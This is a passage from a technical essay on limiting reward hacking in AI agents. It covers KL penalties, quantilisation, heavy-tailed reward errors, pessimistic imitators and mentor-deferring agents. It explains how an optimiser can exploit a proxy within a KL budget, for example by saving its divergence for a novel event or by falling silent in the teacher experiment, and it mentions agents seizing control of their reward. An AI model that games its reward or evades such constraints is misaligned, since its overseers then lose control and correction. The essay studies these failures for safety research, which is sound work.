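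Miao and colleagues then measure how far a new response lies from the base policy's responses in this compressed space. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between features. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 is half a standard deviation in the first but five in the second. They penalize the policy for this distance during training, and show that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the compressed space.

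Miao and colleagues used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to identify responses that exploited the reward model. Those responses consistently appeared as outliers across four language models and fifteen datasets, but any exploit that GPT-4 missed would have counted as normal behaviour. The compression can't correct the annotators either. If they reward polish, then polish predicts their preferences, and the compression will keep it.

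### Errors outside every hypothesis

All these estimates depend on the alternatives the learner considers. In the earlier battery example, a thousand learners that all assumed the additives' benefits add up would have agreed closely about the mixture that ruined the cell. Even an ideal Bayesian learner would do no better if it gave a reaction zero probability.

Even a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which doesn't need a hypothesis about what will go wrong, needs assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs look like. Its designers have familiar examples to train it on, but no representative sample of unfamiliar ones. If a dangerous mixture and a safe one have the same features, no rule based on those features can separate them.

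In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study when a learner can detect out-of-distribution data, which they define as data from classes absent in training. They ask whether, with enough training data, a learner will with high probability do nearly as well as the best available detector. They find a condition that any solvable problem must satisfy and prove several impossibility theorems for cases that violate it. They note that some of the conditions behind these theorems may not hold in practice.

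Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that several negative results about OOD detection depend on a strict definition of learning. Uniform learnability requires one amount of data that is enough for every problem in a class. Non-uniform learnability lets the amount vary with the problem, which turns those results positive. The paper provides a learning algorithm for every case in which detection is learnable. However, under the weaker definition, a designer who doesn't know which problem the agent will face may not know when there is enough data.

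These theorems rule out a universal detector, but they allow good detectors for problems with the right structure. For example, a detector might work well if a laboratory restricts its agent to additives from known chemical families. An open-ended objective makes detection harder because the agent keeps changing the range of things the detector has to recognise.

### Does scale help?

Defenders of calibrated caution can reply that these are the failings of small models. A larger model has learned from more text, can represent more hypotheses and may recognise more of its own mistakes. Accuracy also improves with size, and a more accurate reward model leaves fewer errors for an optimiser to find. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation task, accuracy in predicting people's choices rose from 65.8 per cent for reward models with 220 million parameters to 71.4 per cent for those with 3 billion,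 and to 79.5 per cent for the still larger model used as an evaluator.

But the remaining errors may be just as easy to select. When Eisenstein and colleagues selected the response that a reward model scored highest, reward models with different pretraining scored it much lower, and the gap did not disappear as the models grew. Coste and colleagues cite earlier research in which overoptimisation persisted whatever the size of the reward model or its dataset. A more capable network can also be worse at detecting unfamiliar responses if detection depends on the network's errors. Yu and colleagues found that predictors which reproduced the reward model's features more accurately were worse at selecting answers, because they also reproduced the features of unfamiliar responses.

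Research on larger models also gives reason to doubt that their mistakes are independent. Afrin and Shihab cite 2025 research documenting correlated failures across large model families. They also cite a 2026 paper by Kohli on panels of language-model judges, in which, according to its title, nine judges amounted to two effective votes. Using models from several companies may therefore add less protection than their number suggests.

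Another 2026 study they cite, by Josef Chen, covers 67 frontier models and shows that the correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all of them fail on the same question. Suppose three models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and any two are wrong together 1 per cent of the time. All three might fail together 1 per cent of the time, or never. The lowest-score rule works only when at least one member avoids the error, so its reliability depends on how often all the members fail together, which checking each pair would not reveal.

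A frontier model might estimate its uncertainty better than the models in these studies, since Yu and colleagues used one with 3 billion parameters and Barla and colleagues went no higher than 34 billion. Good calibration on examination questions would be only weak evidence of this, because those questions aren't selected for the model's errors. A more relevant test would let an optimiser search for proposals that the model confidently rates highly, then measure how many are as good as predicted. An answer key is enough to check this in school mathematics, but for a new battery chemistry someone has to build the cell and cycle it until it fails.

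## Does staying close to trusted behaviour restrain a capable optimiser?

If nobody can tell how wrong an agent's scores are, a designer can instead limit how far the agent departs from trusted behaviour. Developers of language models commonly do this with a KL penalty. Training then maximises

E[R(x)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where R is the proxy reward for an output x, π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. This doesn't require an estimate of the error in any particular score.

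### What a KL limit allows

The best policy under this penalty has a simple form, which *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses to explain why such systems still exploit their rewards:

π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the base policy gives an output zero probability, the new policy does too, however high its reward. So if the base policy never deletes the backups, the agent never will either. This is the main appeal of a KL limit. But the penalty doesn't distinguish between outputs that the base policy is equally likely to produce, such as a sound proposal and a flawed one, so the new policy favours whichever has the higher proxy reward.

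A KL limit also restricts turning a rare action into a certain one, but the divergence this requires grows only logarithmically with the action's rarity, from 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million action to 20.7 for a one-in-a-billion action. Taking the action only some of the time requires much less. With a limit of 1 nat, an agent can take a one-in-a-billion action about 6 per cent of the time. Keeping that action rarer than one in a million would require a limit of about 0.000006 nats, which would rule out almost any useful change.

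### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter limit, called quantilisation, in a 2016 paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explains the idea in its announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser ranks the base policy's actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what the base policy might do.

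Actions in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest drop out. Write D(a) for the base policy's probability of action a, Q(a) for the quantiliser's and c(a) for the harm the action does, which is never negative. Since Q(a) is at most D(a)/q,

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's. Suppose one in a million of the base policy's proposals does 1,000 units of damage, so the average is 0.001 units per proposal. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 does at most 0.01 units of damage on average, and one with q = 0.01 does at most 0.1. This holds even if the proxy reward ranks every harmful proposal first, and the designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. No other strategy with the same limit on harm has a higher expected utility, because the quantiliser gives the best-ranked actions as much probability as the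 limit allows.

A quantiliser with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats from its base policy. If the base policy takes an action once in a billion times, the quantiliser takes it at most once in a hundred million times. Another policy with the same KL divergence could take that action 13 per cent of the time. Quantilisation limits how much more likely each action can become, whereas KL divergence is an average, so a policy with a low KL divergence can stay close to the base policy on ordinary actions and still make a rare one far more likely.

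The guarantee weakens over many decisions, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilises each of 200 decisions with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10^200 times as likely. If the decisions are independent and their harms add up, the expected total harm is still at most ten times the base policy's. That limit can fail if the harm comes from a combination of actions, such as adding X to a battery cell and then Y. Quantilising whole plans instead restores the limit, but the agent would then choose at random from the best tenth of the plans that the base policy would produce. For an unsolved research problem, perhaps none of those would succeed.

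*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides an action's true worth into an explicit reward that the agent can see and an implicit reward that it can't. The guarantee also requires an upper limit on the implicit reward. Suppose half the demonstrated actions have an implicit reward of +100 and half have −100. The average is 0, so the demonstrations as a whole look harmless. But if the explicit reward favours the second half, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 picks only those actions and gets an implicit reward of −100 every time. When the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

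Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, the agent had to make a simulated robot hop forward, but the explicit reward was for leaning forward. Agents that maximised the explicit reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Most of the protection in these tests therefore came from imitating people, and selecting among their actions added little.

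### Rare but enormous errors

A KL limit still lets a policy take some rare actions much more often than the base policy does, which matters most when the proxy reward occasionally contains a huge error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential function. They prove that some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy and being no more useful than it.

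In their construction, outputs with errors above a large threshold t appear with probability c/t, which raises the average proxy reward by at least about c. The table shows how far this moves the policy from the base policy when c = 10. The base policy's chance of an error above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Error exploited (t) | How often | KL with heavy tail | KL with light tail |
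|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

If the errors have a heavy tail, the agent can get the same gain with less and less divergence by exploiting larger errors less often. The rest of the time it behaves like the base policy, so its average usefulness hardly changes. With a light tail, the same gain still requires about 10 nats of divergence. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty enough makes the optimal policy arbitrarily good. They doubt that independence holds in practice.

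They also looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences. Most of the scores were close to normally distributed, though one test was ambiguous. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but a policy that used the best one 1 per cent of the time would be about 13 nats from the base policy and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The problem therefore seems unlikely to affect chatbots trained on reward models like these. It could affect an agent that earns money, because financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would prevent it, but a trading agent would then receive the same reward for a very large loss as for an even larger one.

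### When the base policy is an imitation

These results all assume that the base policy is trusted. In practice, it is usually a model trained to predict what trusted people would do, and such a model can predict well without being a safe reference. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example about a coin that explains why.

Suppose the trusted policy never shows heads, and the base policy shows heads with probability 0.005. The KL divergence of the trusted policy from the base policy is only about 0.005 nats, so the base policy is an excellent imitation. A new policy identical to the base policy has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the trusted policy, because it sometimes shows heads. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which would require two policies close to a third to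 be close to each other.

Training a predictor reduces the divergence of the trusted policy from the predictor. This penalises the predictor mainly for giving too little probability to things people do, and hardly at all for giving a little probability to things they never do. An optimiser can then make those things much more likely. For example, if the predictor gives a 0.5 per cent chance of deleting the backups, an agent allowed to diverge from the predictor by 1 nat can raise that chance to 30 per cent.

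Cohen and colleagues prove that more training doesn't remove these leftover probabilities, even for an ideal learner. Their learner uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of perfect prediction from data. It considers every computer program that could be producing the demonstrator's actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), so shorter ones count for more, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts. The weighted average of the programs' predictions is the learner's own prediction and serves as the base policy.

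The theorem concerns an event that has never happened before and that a short program can recognise. Once such an event occurs, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward from then on while staying within a small KL distance of the imitator. That distance depends on a small constant and the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward function and a number that sets the target reward. It doesn't depend on how long the agent acts or how safely the demonstrator behaved.

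The proof takes any program that the imitator considers and adds a few lines, so that the program behaves as before until the event happens and pursues the reward from then on. If the addition is Δ bits long, the altered program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two make the same predictions until the event happens, so data gathered before then cannot change their relative weight. At that point, altered programs therefore hold at least about 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator then gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that a reward-seeking policy gives it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the imitator's, so it is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

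With Δ = 20, the altered programs hold about a millionth of the weight, and the total penalty is at most 13.9 nats however many more actions the agent takes. Almost all of the penalty comes at the start, because the imitator uses the agent's earlier actions as further evidence about the demonstrator. Suppose the agent takes two reward-seeking actions, each of which the original programs gave odds of a thousand to one against. The altered programs, which predicted both, now hold about half the weight. After a few more such actions, the imitator predicts that the agent will keep seeking reward, so doing so adds almost nothing to the penalty. An agent that can wait can imitate the base policy until a suitable event occurs and save its whole budget for that moment.

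More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, because some very large numbers have very short descriptions. For example, "step 10^100 has arrived" is a simple event that no dataset will ever include. No agent will ever reach that step either, so simple new events are harder for a real agent to find than the proof implies. But new events do occur within ordinary lifetimes, such as the start of a new year or the first failure of a new instrument. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

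Whether the permitted policy is dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent could get the highest reward permanently by taking control of how people deliver it, and that in some settings only such unsafe strategies come close to the maximum. If a safe policy could earn nearly as much, the constraint would still be weak, by the theorem, but the agent might do no harm.

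Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance can make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.01, an agent can move 1 per cent of its probability to the action with the highest reward, even if the base policy would never take it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under this kind of limit, the only actions that become more likely are optimal for the proxy reward, even when the base policy imitates the demonstrator perfectly.

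### The silent teacher

To test whether a real language model has the same weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The open model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's base policy. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens.

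They gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats, and built the limit into the network so the agent could not exceed it. They had first tried the usual per-token penalty but couldn't find a good setting, because a low penalty had no effect once the agent discovered a rewarding strategy, and a high one kept it from learning anything.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which scores 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget at the start to establish the silence and needed very little to continue it, as the theory predicts. With 10 nats, the budget was too small to guarantee silence, but the agent used nearly all of it moving in that direction and had moderate success.

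A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the base policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people the model had learned to imitate.

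GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the policy that had been optimised less.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model over 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model over 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent over 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The 20-nat agent therefore won only 11.3 per cent of its comparisons with the base model. Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations without increasing the budget, which halved the divergence available per token. But the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. A limit that looks strict per token can thus allow a large total divergence. At 0.01 nats per token, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens has a budget of 1,000 nats.

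The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a predictor leaves some probability on simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, and that an optimiser can find and exploit it. It does not test the claim that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple in general, because silence is simple regardless of the reward it earns. The theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the full failure. A silent teacher is also a far less serious failure than an agent that takes control of its own reward.

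### An overconfident base policy

The ideal imitator is too uncertain about what the demonstrator might do in a new situation. Ordinary neural networks can be too confident instead. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found this in simulated robotics, using networks trained to imitate expert movements by predicting an average movement and a spread around it. The networks were most confident away from the experts' paths, where they had the least training data, with the predicted spread falling to nearly zero.

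The KL penalty contains the squared gap between the agent's average movement and the base policy's, divided by twice the square of the base policy's spread. For a gap of 0.5, this term is 0.5 when the spread is 0.5, 50 when it is 0.05, and 5,000 when it is 0.005. When the spread is very small, the penalty forces the agent to copy the base policy's poor guesses, and training becomes slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a base policy whose spread grows with distance from the demonstrations, and their agents learned much better.

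This improves learning but loosens the constraint in unfamiliar situations, where Cohen and colleagues expect a capable agent to exploit it. Making the spread narrow everywhere would also be unsafe, because the constraint would then hold the agent to guesses that nobody has reason to trust.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proposes a base policy that does neither. The policy is an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, rather than averaging over them. These lowest values usually add up to less than 1, and the remaining probability is the chance that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

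Suppose three models of a battery researcher remain plausible.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a control experiment | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repeat the last test | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Delete the backups | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.20 |

An equal average would give deletion a probability of about 1.7 per cent, which an optimiser could amplify. The pessimistic rule gives it a probability of zero, which an optimiser cannot raise under any finite KL budget.

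If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the lowest probability any of them assigns to an action can't be higher than the demonstrator's own. Lowering the reference probabilities can only increase the KL divergence, so the agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. Any agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator therefore also stays within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and can never do anything the demonstrator would never do. The problem in the coin example doesn't arise here, because the imitator gives heads zero probability as long as the true coin is among the plausible models.

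The imitator has to count many models as plausible to keep the true demonstrator in the set. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true model's starting weight, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. If the demonstrator's program is a million bits long, that starting weight is 2^(−1,000,000), and α would have to be even smaller. The imitator would then have to keep a vast number of models, any one of which could block an action.

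Cohen and colleagues point to a more encouraging result about how often the imitator asks for help. The cube of its probability of asking, summed over all steps, is finite. That probability can therefore exceed 10 per cent on only a finite number of steps, though the number could be very large. In the extreme case where the plausible models agree on nothing, the imitator can only ask for help.

Nobody can yet compute this imitator, because it has to weigh every program that might describe the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues say that how to approximate it is an open question. They suggest an ensemble of models might be a step in the right direction, but are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important possibility. Barla and colleagues' combined policy also uses the lowest probability in an ensemble, which shows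 that taking the minimum is practical. The hard part is making sure that at least one model in the ensemble assigns a low probability to actions the demonstrator would refuse to take.

### Useful change and harmful change

In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, readers debated whether imitation is the weak point. One argued that if a situation is familiar enough to predict the reward, it is probably familiar enough to predict normal behaviour too. Another replied that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when it took steps they would never have thought of. The exchange also produced a suggestion to check whether behaviour looks normal in summary as well as token by token, since a teacher who never speaks, for example, would stand out immediately in a summary of the conversation.

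A limit on total KL divergence has trouble separating useful change from harmful change because the useful change can have the higher divergence. The 200-token letter that consistently picks one of two equally good words is about 139 nats from its base model, while the teacher's silence had a divergence of less than 20 nats. A limit loose enough to allow the letter would also allow the silence.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the KL penalty limits how much the policy can learn. The paper instead steers training towards policies whose expected reward barely changes when they are slightly altered, on the theory that the proxy is more accurate there. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) corrects the reward itself. With an ordinary reward model, policies did much better with a KL penalty than without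 one, but with a pessimistic one, they did better without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty mainly made up for overestimated rewards, and that it holds the policy back once something else corrects them.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested KL penalties on a task where a model could exploit flaws in its grader. Without regularisation, the exploitation rate reached 49.8 per cent. Strengthening an ordinary KL penalty suppressed the exploits, but largely by preventing useful change, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. The paper's own KL penalty compares the policy's outputs with what the initial model would write in its default persona, the character it adopts when nobody assigns it another. This suppressed the exploits and kept the improvement in accuracy. The method works because the default persona rarely writes such exploits. An exploit made up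 of steps that the default persona would also take would therefore incur little penalty.

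## Can an agent avoid dangers that nobody has listed?

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, restrict an agent based on what its actions might lead to, rather than how unusual they are, as a limit on divergence does. The designers don't have to specify which outcomes are bad. Cohen and Hutter prove that if their agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause any particular kind of event, including disasters that nobody thought to forbid.

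The agent is idealised, with far more computing power than any real machine, but it is free of several conditions that limit practical methods. It does not need to encounter the same situation twice, and its environment can change over time. The main requirement is that the true environment is among the world-models it considers, which are programs that predict the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far.

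### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent gives each world-model a starting share of its belief and updates the shares by Bayes' rule. At each step it ranks the models and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a fraction β of its belief. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among the models it kept:

π_β = argmax over π of min over ν in M_β of V_ν(π)

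Here M_β is the set of kept models and V_ν(π) is the value of policy π if model ν is true. Suppose the battery agent has four world-models and two options.

| World-model | Share of belief | Known recipe | New mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the agent keeps the first three models. The worst case is 0.60 for the mixture and 0.50 for the recipe, so it makes the mixture. With β = 0.99, it also keeps the fourth model, in which the mixture ruins everything, so it makes the recipe.

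Pessimism alone would stop the agent from learning about the mixture, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its belief in them, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were right. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Suppose β is 0.99, the draw gives the mentor 0.90, and the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The agent's worst-case value is 0.50, so it defers with probability 0.20. It also defers whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

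Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. Both results hold with probability 1 if the true environment and the mentor's actual policy are among the models the agent considers.

### Why the agent respects precedent

Let E be any kind of event that has not happened yet, such as additives X and Y meeting in a cell. Let μ be the true world-model, and let μ_E be a model that makes the same predictions as μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

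The two models make identical predictions until E happens, so no evidence gathered before then can favour either one. If μ_E starts with c_E times the weight of μ, that ratio stays the same until E happens. If μ_E holds more than 1 − β of the agent's belief, the other models together hold less than β, so the agent must keep μ_E. Any action that would cause E now has a worst-case value of zero, since rewards are never negative. The agent does something else if any policy has a worst-case value above zero, and otherwise it defers.

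This argument fails only if μ loses so much weight that μ_E drops out of the set. Misleading evidence can cause that, but the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. The result is:

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

where w(μ) is the starting weight of the true model. Suppose that every extra bit of program halves a model's weight, and that it takes 20 bits to recognise E and switch off the reward. Then c_E is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. If w(μ) is 0.5, an assurance of 99 per cent requires 1 − β to be about 5 × 10^(−9), so the agent can ignore only five billionths of its belief. A starting weight of 0.5 may look generous, but Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first and using the resulting beliefs as the prior.

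The designers never have to describe E. The same β covers every event with a c_E of at least 2^(−20) at once, because protection against any of them can fail only if the weight of μ collapses. Cohen and Hutter also show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, and that it has no incentive to cause an unprecedented event as a means to reward. For example, an agent that has never disabled its own off switch would expect no reward from doing so in the worst case.

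Cohen, Bengio and colleagues later used similar altered programs to argue against KL limits. Their imitator averages over the programs, whereas an agent that plans for the worst case lets any one of them rule out an action.

The theorem covers only events that a program can recognise from the history and the proposed action within set limits on time and memory. If working out whether an action leads to disaster exceeds those limits, the agent may have no model that predicts the disaster.

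### Harmless events are unprecedented too

The theorem applies to the start of a new year as well as to a fire. Suppose one altered model predicts zero reward from the first step of 2027 onwards. No policy can avoid that date, so every policy then has a worst-case value of zero and the agent defers to the mentor. A single ordinary action by the mentor brings the usual reward, which refutes the altered model.

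One such action matters little, but the bound implies that the agent defers to the mentor on every step that is as easy to describe as the danger. This is an inference from the theorem, not a result in Cohen and Hutter's paper. Specifying step n takes about log₂ n bits, plus overhead for the rest of the rule, which we assume is 10 bits. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid a 20-bit danger must then leave its first 2^10 steps to the mentor. In the table, w(μ) remains 0.5.

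| Bits needed to describe the danger | 1 − β for 99% assurance | Opening steps left to the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 × 10^(−9) | about 1,000 |
| 40 | 5 × 10^(−15) | about 1 billion |
| 100 | 4 × 10^(−33) | about 10^27 |

At one decision a minute, a billion decisions take about 2,000 years. Deferrals eventually stop because there are a limited number of short descriptions, but this may happen far too late to matter.

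A defender can reply that only the bits added to an existing world-model count. A good model of a laboratory already represents fires, so the addition only has to identify the right variable, and picking one variable out of a billion takes 30 bits. However, the same 10-bit overhead brings the total to 40 bits, which is the 40-bit row of the table.

A better reply is that designers could choose a prior that gives very little weight to rules about dates and step numbers. That would remove most of these deferrals, but it would weaken the guarantee against dangers that depend on time, such as a solvent that becomes explosive after a year in storage. Designers would face the same choice over serial numbers, the last digits of readings and unfamiliar words. Each time they decide that a kind of novelty can be ignored, they are partly deciding what is dangerous, and the design was meant to make that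 decision unnecessary.

The agent has no need to defer when it can avoid a novelty. If a new electrolyte arrives, for example, the agent can keep using the old one, and it leaves the new one alone until the mentor happens to use it during some other deferral. Even then, the precedent may not cover using the electrolyte in a cell above 40 degrees, and a larger β makes the agent sensitive to finer distinctions of this kind.

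### What the guarantee asks of the mentor

The bound doesn't cover anything that happens while the mentor is acting. If the mentor makes a catastrophic mistake once in 100,000 decisions, 1,000 deferrals add about 1 per cent to the risk, the same as the bound allows for the agent's own actions. Ten thousand deferrals add nearly 10 per cent. The real risk could be higher, because many deferrals come in new situations, where people are more likely to make mistakes.

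The mentor's actions can also rule out models that keep the agent cautious. Suppose the mentor once deletes some old backups to save space, and rewards continue. That refutes the model in which any deletion leads to disaster. From then on, only more specific models protect the agent, such as one that predicts disaster if the last remaining copy is deleted.

The mentor may also complete something the agent has set up. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer judging whether the choices come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one is therefore certain to become 99 per cent sure of the bias at some point. This would seldom happen if the mentor made every choice.

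But becoming 99 per cent sure is also an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not make the choice that causes it. Together, the two theorems imply that the mentor usually makes that choice. The agent brings the observer close to the threshold, and an ordinary coin flip then takes the observer past it. In a laboratory, the agent could prepare a row of cells with additive X, and the mentor could then add Y as usual.

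The design requires less of the mentor than many forms of oversight do, because the mentor only has to act well and doesn't have to spot the danger in somebody else's plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that people we would trust not to wander into a disaster may still fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one.

### From an ideal agent to a real one

Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent, but it compares every possible future up to the agent's planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, that horizon is 459 steps. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards, the algorithm would have to compare about 10^414 futures. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as tractable only when its set of models is very simple, and hope that practical approximations will preserve their results.

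A smaller set of models is easier to compute with, but it may not include the true model, as realizability requires. Cohen and Hutter can let their agent consider every computable world-model, so it is hard to argue that the true one is missing. An ensemble of ten neural networks almost certainly leaves it out. The ensemble would also have to include an altered copy of the true model for each danger, and training networks to fit the same record gives no particular reason to expect that one of them will predict disaster from an untried mixture.

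The performance results are also purely asymptotic, so they don't limit how long the agent takes to match its mentor or how much it loses in the meantime. They compare the agent with the mentor starting from whatever situation the agent has reached. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that an agent can meet this kind of standard after ruining its prospects. For example, an agent that has wrecked the laboratory only has to do as well as the mentor would from that point.

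### Learning when some mistakes are final

Stronger performance guarantees are difficult because of traps, which are situations that permanently reduce the reward an agent can get. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes an environment where one action gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other leads to zero reward for ever, and a second environment where the two actions are swapped. Without further information, no agent can do well in both.

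Kosoy's agent can delegate an action to an adviser, who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour, and discards those that become too improbable. It draws one at random according to its beliefs and follows the policy that is best under it. It acts alone only if every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking the same action. As long as the true hypothesis stays on the list, any action the agent takes alone is one the adviser might have taken, and so is not a trap.

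In Kosoy's result, if the effective planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on average loss falls tenfold, while the bound on the number of delegations rises only tenfold. Loss is measured against the best possible policy, unlike in Cohen and Hutter's result. However, the bound on loss weakens as the number of hypotheses, N, grows. Even if we ignore the other factors, this worst-case bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about N^6 steps, which is 10^36 steps for a million hypotheses. Kosoy constructed the algorithm to prove the bound, and the analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, situations and actions.

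*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that could be learned if mistakes were harmless, the paper's algorithm can avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

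The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also pursue reward, in environments with infinitely many situations. Its agent needs a measure of distance between situations, not probabilities over world-models, and asks for help when the current situation is too far from any it has seen. The paper assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, less reliably as the similarity decreases.

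The agent's average loss relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both fall to zero, but the bound on loss depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions in which situations can differ. After T steps, the bound on average loss is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps in one dimension and 10^22 times as many in ten. The distance measure also has to be right. If it treats a cell with X and Y as close to a cell with X alone, the agent won't ask the mentor.

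### Bounding the chance of harm

Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and checks each proposed action with a separate guardrail. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could overrule that member's warning, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct one.

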